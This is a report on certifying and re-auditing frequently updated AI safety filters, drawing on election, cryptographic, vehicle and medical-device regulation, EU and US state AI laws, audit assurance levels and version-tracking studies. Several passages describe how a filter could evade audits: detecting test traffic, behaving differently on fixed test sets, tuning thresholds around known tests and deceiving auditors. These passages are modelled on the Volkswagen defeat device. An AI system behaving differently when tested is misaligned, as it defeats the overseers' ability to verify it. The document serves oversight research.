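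A manufacturer that changes a certified system normally has to submit it again. A change too small to materially alter how the system works can take a shorter route, but a laboratory has to assess it and the EAC has to agree that it qualifies.

Gambling regulators check slot machines in much the same way. GLI-11, a technical standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, requires that an inspector be able to check a machine's control program from outside. If the machine computed its own hash, altered software could display the hash the inspector expects. Checks on voting machines have the same weakness when the machine computes its own hash or officials rely on the manufacturer's tool to compute it.

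For elections, the guidelines add a second defence called software independence, which requires that an undetected error in a voting system's software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Voting systems usually meet this requirement with paper ballots. Officials can count a sample by hand and compare it with the machine's totals, so they can discover a wrong result without knowing which software caused it.

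The nearest equivalent for a filter would be having people review a random sample of the messages it let through. This would be less conclusive than a recount. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and the filter misses 10% of those, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 messages to find one miss. Reviewers may also disagree about which messages are harmful, which happens much less often with marks on a ballot.

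### Cryptographic modules

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data have to use encryption modules validated under a federal standard, currently FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US standards agency NIST runs jointly with Canada, reviews the results. The certificate lists the module's vendor, its version and the operating environment in which the laboratory tested it.

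The standard also requires a module to check the integrity of its own software and to report its version, so that an administrator can compare the version with the certificate. These checks protect against accidents and some tampering, but agencies still have to confirm that they have installed the validated version and set it up as the certificate specifies.

NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026) explains that when a validated module is patched, the certificate still covers the original version but not the patched one, because nobody has tested the changed code. Like FedRAMP, NIST generally favours using the patched module, and it strongly recommends that the vendor then have a laboratory test the new version quickly.

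NIST has tried to reduce the cost of retesting by sorting changes into types. Its *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) lists eleven kinds of submission, including ones for rebranded modules, changes that don't affect security, and fixes for published vulnerabilities. Only some modules need a full submission. By May 2025, according to the change log in the manual's 2025 edition, NIST had added a section on interim validation and set minimum tests even for changes that don't affect security.

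The queue can still be long. NIST assigns reports to reviewers "as resources become available" (*Modules In Process List*). The tracking site sec-certs lists one Intel module as spending at least 341 days in this process, including 250 waiting for review to start (*FIPS 140 MIP entry*). This is only one example, and it doesn't show how long the expedited route for vulnerability fixes takes. But a company that released a new filter every week would be on its 49th version by the end of a process that long.

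Developers don't always wait for a certificate before releasing a new version. Geomys, which is taking the Go programming language's cryptographic module through validation, reported that version 1.26.0 of the module had already shipped with the language while Geomys was still preparing the validation report. Geomys had completed the algorithm and functional tests, but the new version didn't yet have a certificate.

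A module can also lose its current status without changing. NIST scheduled all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies could use those modules in new systems only until that date. A filter certificate might also need an expiry date, because a test set from 2024 may not cover the ways people misuse models in 2026.

### Vehicle type approval

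In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. The authority, or a technical service working for it, tests one or more examples of the type. It can't test every car, so it also examines the manufacturer's arrangements for making later cars match the approved type. This is known as conformity of production. The authority can return to the factory to inspect those arrangements and check vehicles or test records.

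Software has made it harder to tie an approval to the car in use, because a manufacturer can now change a car's steering or braking after selling it. Under UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, an authority must approve both each vehicle type and the manufacturer's system for managing software updates. The certificate for that system is valid for at most three years.

Regulation 156 also provides for software identification numbers, each covering the software relevant to one UN regulation. The number for steering, for example, is R79SWIN because Regulation 79 covers steering. If the car stores the number, an inspector must be able to read it through a standard interface such as the diagnostic port. The manufacturer must protect the number against unauthorised changes and keep records linking it to specific software versions and their integrity data, such as hashes.

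A car manufacturer assigns the software identification number and has to change it only when a software change requires an extension of the approval or a new one. Unlike a hash, the number doesn't change with every edit, so a garage or inspector can check whether a car has the approved steering software without knowing about every harmless revision. This check is reliable only if the manufacturer judges changes correctly and keeps accurate records.

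Before each update, the manufacturer has to assess and record whether the update affects any approved system. If the update would affect compliance, the manufacturer must go to the authority before releasing it. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release it without asking. The authority has to check periodically that the manufacturer is making these decisions properly, particularly when it chose not to notify anyone, and may do so by examining a sample.

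For a filter, an authority might similarly let a company fix a spelling mistake in the policy text without approval but require a review before it changes the blocking threshold. However, nobody can reliably tell from a description which changes to a classifier matter. A car manufacturer may be able to trace which parts of the braking code a revision touches, whereas retraining a classifier can alter its response to any message. The filter company would therefore have to measure the effect of retraining before deciding whether it needed a review.

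### Medical devices with pre-approved changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission if a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for devices that use machine learning, because manufacturers expect to retrain them. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without another submission.

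The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing part includes the data the manufacturer will use and the performance a new version must achieve. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must keep its intended use.

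Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to release a model retrained on scans from additional hospitals without a new submission, provided that the model detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the approved version. If the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it needs a new submission however well the model performs.

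US rules require stand-alone medical software to display its unique device identifier at startup or through a menu, so that users can identify what is in use. The identifier includes the version number if the company distributes the software without packaging, such as by download. The manufacturer does most of the checking. It has to test each change according to the plan and keep records under its quality system, and the FDA can inspect those records. A hospital can use the identifier to see which version it has, but not to confirm that the manufacturer ran the required tests.

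Many US devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Section 515C also requires that earlier device to be the version the FDA cleared or approved, not one the manufacturer later changed under a plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes could move the standard of comparison a long way without a new review.

The same could easily happen with a filter. Suppose a company lets each weekly version have a miss rate up to 0.2 percentage points higher than the previous version's. After 52 weeks the miss rate could have risen by 10.4 points, even though every version passed. If the company instead compares every version with the audited one, the total rise can't exceed 0.2 points, apart from sampling error.

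### Volkswagen and the limits of identity checks

These methods help establish which software is in use, but none guarantees that it behaves the same way for an inspector as for everyone else. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced their effectiveness on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

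The cars Volkswagen sold ran the same software as the cars it submitted for testing, so a hash would have matched on every one. A trusted build would also have included the cheating code. Someone reading the source code might have noticed that it checked for test conditions, but emissions regulators tested exhaust gases and did not routinely review engine software.

Researchers discovered the problem by testing the cars on ordinary roads. In 2013, a team at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after California's regulator had run further tests and while American officials were refusing to approve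 its next models.

An EPA certificate covers only cars that match the description in the manufacturer's application, and manufacturers have to disclose devices that reduce the effectiveness of emissions controls. Volkswagen had not disclosed the one in its cars. The EPA therefore argued that the cars on sale were not the design it had certified, even though they contained the same software as the test cars. An auditor could similarly require a company to declare every condition under which its filter behaves differently. This wouldn't prevent the company from lying, but it would make an undeclared exemption a clear breach.

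A filter can detect a test in more ways than a car can. The serving code could check the account, the network address or the rate of requests. A company could also treat an auditor differently by accident, for example if its engineers exempted the auditor's account from rate limits and unintentionally sent its traffic to a different server. If the company trained the classifier on messages resembling the audit's test set, the weights themselves could make it behave differently on the test, which reading the source code would not reveal.

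The European Union responded to the diesel emissions scandal by adding road tests with portable equipment to its approval process, starting with new types of car in September 2017. Testers don't need to know which software a car contains to run these tests. A filter auditor could do the equivalent by sending realistic messages through ordinary accounts.

### Which methods suit a filter that changes every week?

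The EAC and NIST certify a fixed version in full, which suits products that rarely change because testing and review are slow. NIST's advice to patch first and revalidate later works when patches are occasional, but a company that releases one every week may never run a validated version.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, concludes that any change to an AI system's data, algorithm or training process is likely to require complete revalidation. It notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the finished model. It also concludes that keeping a safety justification up to date may be feasible only for systems that need very few updates.

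That would rule out a filter retrained every week. A nuclear plant can choose to leave a system alone for years, but a company that stops updating its filter leaves known bypasses open. Complete revalidation may also cost much less for a filter than for a system controlling machinery, because a computer can run 10,000 stored messages through the filter overnight. A person still has to label new messages and look for new bypasses.

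Binary equivalence can keep up with weekly releases if the build system produces the evidence automatically each time, but not if it requires a special project, as it did at Huawei. Binary equivalence would cover only the serving code, so an auditor would still need a hash of the weights. The auditor could also keep copies of the code and weights for later comparison.

Regulation 156 and the FDA's change control plans suit frequent updates better, since both allow changes without prior approval. The FDA's approach looks like the better basis for filters because the manufacturer agrees to specific tests in advance instead of judging for itself which changes matter. Regulation 156 adds the useful idea that an authority should examine a sample of the decisions the manufacturer made alone.

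For example, a company could have permission to retrain its classifier every week on newly discovered bypasses. Before each release, it would run the audit's harmful items and compare the results with those of the approved version, separately for each kind of harm. It would also publish a new version identifier linked to hashes of the whole configuration. The auditor would repeat the tests on a few randomly chosen releases. A change that added a new kind of harm, removed part of the policy or exempted a group of customers would need a separate review.

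Someone outside the company should keep some of the test items secret. If engineers retrain the filter every week and test it on the same 3,000 messages each time, they will tend to choose versions that do well on those messages, even if they never train on them. The miss rate could then fall on the fixed set while staying the same on real requests. The auditor can reduce this risk by regularly replacing some of the items, but should test the approved version on the new items too, to keep the comparison fair.

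Even this arrangement lacks the access to the product that voting officials, garages and casino inspectors have. They can connect a device to the machine in front of them, but a hosted filter runs on the company's servers, and users see whatever version identifier the company chooses to send.

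## When do AI rules require a changed filter to be audited again?

None of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States requires an outside auditor to retest a safety filter every time it changes. Many of these rules apply to the model rather than to the served system, which includes the filter. Under those rules, a company can replace the filter without changing what the law regulates.

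| Rule | Applies to | What triggers a duty | Does a filter change count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system | A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment | Yes, if it was unplanned and affects compliance |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model | Duties are continuous, with no trigger for a new audit | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice | The model, and the company's case that its risks are acceptable | Anything that seriously weakens that case requires an updated report | Yes, if the case relied on the filter |
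| California's SB 53 | The model and the developer's safety framework | A new or "substantially modified" model requires a public report | Not mentioned, and the developer sets the criterion |
| New York's RAISE Act | The model and the framework | The same | Not mentioned, but a state office can make rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The model and the framework | The same, plus an outside audit every year from 2028 | Only as far as the framework covers filters |

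### European rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management and accuracy. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so even a repeated assessment may not involve an outside auditor.

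The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a hiring assistant with a filter that blocks discriminatory remarks about applicants. Raising the blocking threshold so far that the company's original evidence on risk no longer holds would probably count as a substantial modification, but rewriting the filter's code without altering any decision probably wouldn't.

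A provider can avoid some reassessments by describing changes in advance, much as medical device makers do in the United States with predetermined change control plans. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider decided on at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. The exemption doesn't mention other systems, but the words "not foreseen or planned" seem to allow planned changes to them in a similar way. The hiring company could, for example, have its first assessment cover every threshold from 0.75 to 0.85.

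As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk rules to most of the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so its filter is more likely to matter under the Act's rules for models. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate their models and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A filter is one way to mitigate those risks, but the Act doesn't specify when a changed filter needs a new evaluation.

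The Commission's guidelines on these rules don't settle the question either. Their numerical test for a substantial modification is based on computing power, and *Silent Updates* notes that it applies mainly to fine-tuning, or further training of a model. Editing a filter's threshold or policy text uses no training compute, even if it greatly changes what users can obtain.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering filters. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible mitigation. A company that signs must report why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, and update the report if it has reason to think something has "materially undermined" that justification. If the justification relied on a filter missing less than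 5% of requests for help with biological weapons, a change that doubled the miss rate would presumably require an update. The company is the first to judge whether its justification still holds.

The code also lets signatories choose who checks their risk management, but they must assign responsibility for this assurance and report the results to their boards (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*).

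### State laws in the United States

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, shows that all three laws cover developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million.

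The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires all frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". In that report, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must publish and follow a separate framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

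The law defines a frontier model by how a developer trained it, and defines deployment as making the model available for uses that include "combination with other software". On the most natural reading, a separate filter is other software, so replacing it doesn't modify the model. Neither these definitions nor the provisions on frameworks and transparency reports mention filters. However, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". It could therefore commit to reporting major filter changes or choose a criterion that excludes them.

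Anthropic's redeployment of its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 shows why the criterion matters. The model had a new safety filter but unchanged weights, according to *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how audits of hosted models expire. Under the natural reading of SB 53, the new filter alone would not have required a new transparency report. But an auditor who had measured the old filter's miss rate would have had no figure for the new one.

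New York's law has the same trigger. The legislature replaced the original text in 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states the aim as "to create more transparency". IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from a risk and insurance publisher, notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules to implement the law. That office might be able to clarify whether a filter change meets the trigger.

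Companies that only host other developers' models, or build products on them, are not frontier developers under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud company that puts its own filter around someone else's model therefore has no reporting duty for that filter. Such a filter can differ a great deal from the developer's own safeguards, as it did on Microsoft's service in 2025.

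These rules cover only filters that guard against catastrophic risks. California and Illinois define these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company that weakened its filter for self-harm or hate speech would probably not trigger any of these duties, even if the change affected millions of people.

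A filter change could still create a legal problem because California and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company advertises that its biology filter misses less than 5% of harmful requests, then raises the threshold and keeps repeating the figure, it may be breaking the law. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that had no reason to suspect the miss rate had changed might be protected. Either way, the company can comply by withdrawing the claim, without retesting the filter.

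#### What the Illinois audit will examine

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

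The law calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the provisions on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to measure a filter's miss rate or check that the deployed filter is the tested version.

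However, the framework can bring filters into the audit because the developer has to comply with it. If the developer promises in its framework that staff will test every new biology classifier before release, the auditor could choose 20 of the year's releases at random and ask for the test records. One missing record would be a deviation to consider, even if that classifier worked well. Vaguer promises make the audit easier, because the auditor would have much less to check if the framework said only that the company "uses appropriate safeguards".

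The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take away hashes of the filter's files would struggle to tell a year later whether the filter had changed. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the report would be a useful place to record the hashes.

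Audits are due on set dates, whether or not the product has changed. A developer who breaks the law can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but deploying an unaudited filter is not in itself a violation.

### How much assurance an audit gives about the deployed filter

Even if a law does require an audit, the result may say little about the filter that users meet. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, calls its four levels of assurance AAL-1 to AAL-4. The statements in this table are invented examples of what an auditor at each level could say about a deployed filter:

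| Level | Main evidence | What the auditor could say | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing through an API, with filters on and off | "The version we tested missed 4% of our items. The company says users get this version." | The company could be mistaken, or users could get a different version |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of testing, internal records, interviews, and checks that the tested and deployed systems match | "When we checked, the deployed filter matched the one we tested." | Unsampled products could differ, or the company could be deceiving the auditor |
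| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, with full access to models and decisions | "The deployed filter has stayed within the audited conditions since March." | Someone could have compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware evidence, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | "The servers ran the audited filter, even allowing for attempts to deceive us." | An evasion method that nobody has thought of |

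Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure about both. Illinois's law requires only generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, not a specific level, so two audits under it could provide very different degrees of assurance.

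The matching check at AAL-2 may also work better for models than for filters. Brundage and colleagues list statistical signatures as one method. A statistical signature is a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes it from other models. If an auditor computes the signature from ordinary requests, the signature could stay the same after an engineer raises the filter's threshold, because few of those requests would have scored near the threshold. To detect the change, the auditor would need to include requests that score close to the threshold.

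At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions, including safety exceptions, as the company makes them. An AAL-3 auditor could learn about a filter change the day it happens, while an AAL-1 auditor might not find out until the next audit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have voluntarily given outsiders longer-term access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

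In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms alone don't guarantee that anyone checks the live safeguards. METR's staff at Anthropic could check them if their access includes release records and production server settings. At OpenAI, a check depends on the scope each assessor agreed to, and an assessor who studies only how a model reasons might never look at the filter. Access also doesn't create a duty to retest. If an assessor notices that the filter's threshold has moved from 0.80 to 0.85, someone still has to decide whether the change warrants a retest.

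### Triggers based on what changed

*Silent Updates*, by Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, proposes replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each linked to a different duty. The triggers are designed to fit the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

Under a component trigger, a company that changes part of the system around the model, such as a classifier, system prompt or routing rule, must log and disclose the change within a fixed period. Every deliberate filter update would count, even a threshold change that turned out to have no effect.

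A drift trigger applies when the system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit. The company must then update its documentation. This trigger could catch unintended changes, such as those caused by Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025.

A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation if a model's benchmark scores shift beyond a set limit, if it gains a dangerous capability, or if refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly. A large enough filter change would presumably count, since a user usually can't tell a blocked answer from a refusal. Suppose the limit is three percentage points and the safety set has 1,000 harmful requests, of which the system used to stop 900. If it now stops 880, the company only has to disclose the change, but if it now stops 850, the company has to run the full evaluation. These numbers are invented, and Abraham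 and Bucknall describe their own thresholds as illustrative.

The main advantage of this approach over the state laws is that it would clearly cover filters. But a significant increase in refusals counts as well as a decrease, so a company that fixed a serious vulnerability could have to repeat the full evaluation even though the fix made its system safer. That would again give companies a reason to delay patches, unless they could patch first and complete the evaluation afterwards.

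Another objection is that companies may tune their systems to the fixed tests while behaviour elsewhere gets worse. An engineer could lower the filter's threshold for messages resembling the 1,000 safety requests and raise it for everything else, and the capability trigger would never apply. Abraham and Bucknall accept that any system of thresholds has this weakness. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which they say would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The component trigger provides some protection because it doesn't depend on test results. The company would have to disclose the changed thresholds, and an auditor could then ask why it changed them.

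Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim that AI poses identical risks. Logging a threshold change costs very little. Most of the expense would come from full re-evaluations, so the main dispute is over where to set the capability trigger.

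### How quickly audit evidence expires

Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of internal audit and judge that findings about models, including whether classifiers reliably block harmful content, go out of date fastest because attack methods and models keep changing. In their view, findings about systems such as logging and access control last longer, and findings about governance last longest. An annual audit like Illinois's is therefore much better suited to checking a company's decision-making procedures than to measuring a filter's miss rate.

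Facchini measured how much audit results changed in a year, using fairness audits instead of filter tests. Language models from several providers received a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

Of the four models audited in 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same name but showed a different pattern of bias. All the models favoured founders from elite universities in every run, but in GPT-4.1 this preference had shrunk by about a fifth after a year. The general findings of a filter audit may likewise stay accurate for longer than its exact figures. A finding that a filter struggles with long conversations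 could well remain true after several updates, while a finding that it misses 4% of harmful items may be wrong after the next one.

Facchini can't say why GPT-4.1 changed, partly because the 2025 responses have no record of which model produced them. Each model also had only one repeat run, over a short interval, which isn't enough to estimate ordinary variation. The study is stronger evidence that audited models become unavailable than that models change greatly under the same name.

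Facchini also distinguishes two ways an audit can expire. In product drift, the provider retires the model or redirects its name to another one. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is delivered, for example by replacing a safety filter. Facchini found that providers give dates for product drift but generally not for version drift, though the new filter for Fable 5 was an exception. Four providers offer fixed model versions, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that these versions won't change. Even that promise excludes safety filters, so a customer who pays for a fixed version may still get a different filter.

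Facchini recommends four routines for organisations that build on these models:

- use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request;
- treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed system fingerprint as a reason for a new audit;
- measure the decision as well as the amount, because bias can move from one to the other;
- document the audit's own prompts and scoring rules, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the model.

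DeepSeek's models show why the third routine matters. Between the old model and its successor, the gap between founders from elite and other universities fell from €30,435 to €9,403 in the average amount given to those funded, but rose from 0.07 to 0.33 in the share who received any funding. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement. Testing only one stage of a two-stage filter carries the same risk.

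The second routine helps less with filters because providers rarely announce changes to them. An organisation that relies on a provider's filter would have to repeat a small test regularly or negotiate a right to be told about changes. New York City has a simpler rule for automated hiring tools, under which a bias audit counts as evidence for up to a year. A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce, but a filter that changes in the second week could then run for most of the year without a new audit, while an unchanged filter would have to be audited again when the year ends.

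### A partial re-audit after a threshold change

An auditor often doesn't have to start again after a change, because much of the earlier evidence may still apply. In an invented example, an auditor tests a single-stage filter in March on 3,000 harmful items, 600 for each of five kinds of harm, and 20,000 harmless ones. The filter blocks every item that scores 0.80 or higher, and to pass the audit it must miss at most 5% of the test items for each kind of harm. In June, the company raises the threshold to 0.85 after complaints about false alarms.

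The auditor first compares the hashes of the weights, code, policy text and other settings with those in the March report. If only the threshold has changed, the filter should give every item the same score as before, so the auditor can calculate most of the new decisions without running the filter. Decisions change only for items with scores of at least 0.80 but below 0.85. If anything else has changed, this shortcut may not work.

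The March records contain 30 harmful and 60 harmless items in that range. The filter now lets all of them through:

| | March, threshold 0.80 | June, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful items missed, of 3,000 | 90 (3.0%) | 120 (4.0%) |
| Biological misuse items missed, of 600 | 15 (2.5%) | 33 (5.5%) |
| Harmless items blocked, of 20,000 | 200 (1.0%) | 140 (0.7%) |

The overall miss rate is still below 5%, but the rate for biological misuse is not, because 18 of the 30 newly missed items were of that kind. An auditor who recalculated only the overall rate would have approved the change.

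The calculation assumes that the production version still produces the March scores. To check this, the auditor reruns all 90 items from the affected range, which should now pass, and 300 other harmful items chosen at random. If all 300 give the expected decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that the production version differs from the calculation on no more than about 1% of such items.

Any bypass that experts found in March will still work, because raising the threshold can't block something the filter already let through. But if they failed to find a general bypass in March, they may succeed now, so that finding no longer holds until they try again. The stored scores from their failed attempts are a useful place to start, but experts adapt as they go and might have tried different attacks if an early one had succeeded.

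| Evidence from March | What happens to it in June |
|---|---|
| Review of the code, weights and policy text | Kept, because the hashes match |
| Labels showing which items are harmful | Kept |
| Scores for each item | Kept, after the 390-item check |
| Miss and false alarm rates | Recalculated for each kind of harm |
| Bypasses that worked | Kept |
| Failure to find a general bypass | Lapses until experts test again |

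The auditor also adds some new harmful items, because people may have found new ways to misuse the model since March. The filter has to score these from scratch, and the auditor reports their results separately so that readers can still compare the two sets of rates.

The new finding has to identify both versions and say which results are new. It might read:

> Configuration B differs from configuration A, which we audited in March, only in its blocking threshold (0.85 instead of 0.80). We calculated its results from the March scores and confirmed them by rerunning 390 items. B misses 4.0% of the harmful items overall. It meets the 5% limit for four kinds of harm but exceeds it for biological misuse, at 5.5%. Experts found no general bypass in March, but that finding does not apply to B. Our findings for B no longer apply if any other part of the configuration changes.

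With 600 items, the 95% interval for the biological miss rate is about 4% to 8%, so the true rate could be under the limit. The auditor should still report the failure, because the limit was set in advance and applies to the measured rate.

Under the state laws, the company would probably not have to publish a new report about this change unless its own framework required one. Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, it would have to disclose the new threshold, and the three-point rise for biological misuse might also require a full re-evaluation. If the filter scores each kind of harm separately, the company could instead restore the 0.80 threshold for biological requests alone. The March miss rate for that category would then apply again without another full test, provided the auditor confirmed the setting and found that nothing else had changed.

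## Can an outsider detect that the deployed filter has changed?

An auditor who knows that a company has raised a filter's threshold can work out which earlier findings still hold, but an outsider who hasn't been told must first notice the change. Published documents and version identifiers currently reveal very little about filters. Sending requests and comparing the results can expose an undisclosed change, but this works much better for large changes that affect common decisions than for small changes or those that affect rare decisions.

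### What companies publish

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) scores how well companies document changes to deployed models. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Replicate, that serve models from several developers. One author answered 29 questions about each developer using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. If no company met a criterion, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples.

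The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. These are the counts that matter most for an audit:

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---:|
| A dated or numbered model name in the API | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A model name documented as fixed to one version | 5 |
| A list of which version each moving alias points to | 2 |
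| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety results, but outsiders can't match them to the running system. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. Only Anthropic names the exact version, but some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

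Filters are especially hard to track. Seven of the nine developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. A developer's chatbot and API can therefore have different filters without any public sign of it.

Among the hosts, Replicate comes closest to letting an outsider detect a change. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who recorded the hash can later request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that such versioning is feasible. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash, and the hash would cover a safety filter only if the filter were part of the deployment.

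*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same main conclusion from the documents of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 providers documented the full chain from the evaluated version to the served one. The study also included four small tests of live services. Behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3 and between languages within a single deployment, and one test repeated fixed requests over 30 days to look for changes over time. The study could not determine what caused the variations because no public information tied the services to an evaluated version.

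The two studies may share authors or data. Both rely on public documentation and probably cover many of the same companies, so they should not count as two independent measurements. Their main finding is easy to check, because a single provider with a working link from response to evaluation would refute it. The studies show that a company could change its filter without leaving a public trace, but they don't show how often filters change.

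### Version identifiers in responses

Some APIs return an identifier with each response. The most detailed one that Ristea and Mavroudis could find was OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code meant to identify the server-side configuration that handled the request. In its documentation, OpenAI advises developers to treat a change in the fingerprint as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. About twice a day, they sent a batch of 100 identical requests for each of six model names. They kept the prompt, account, network address and settings constant, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

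| Model name requested | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

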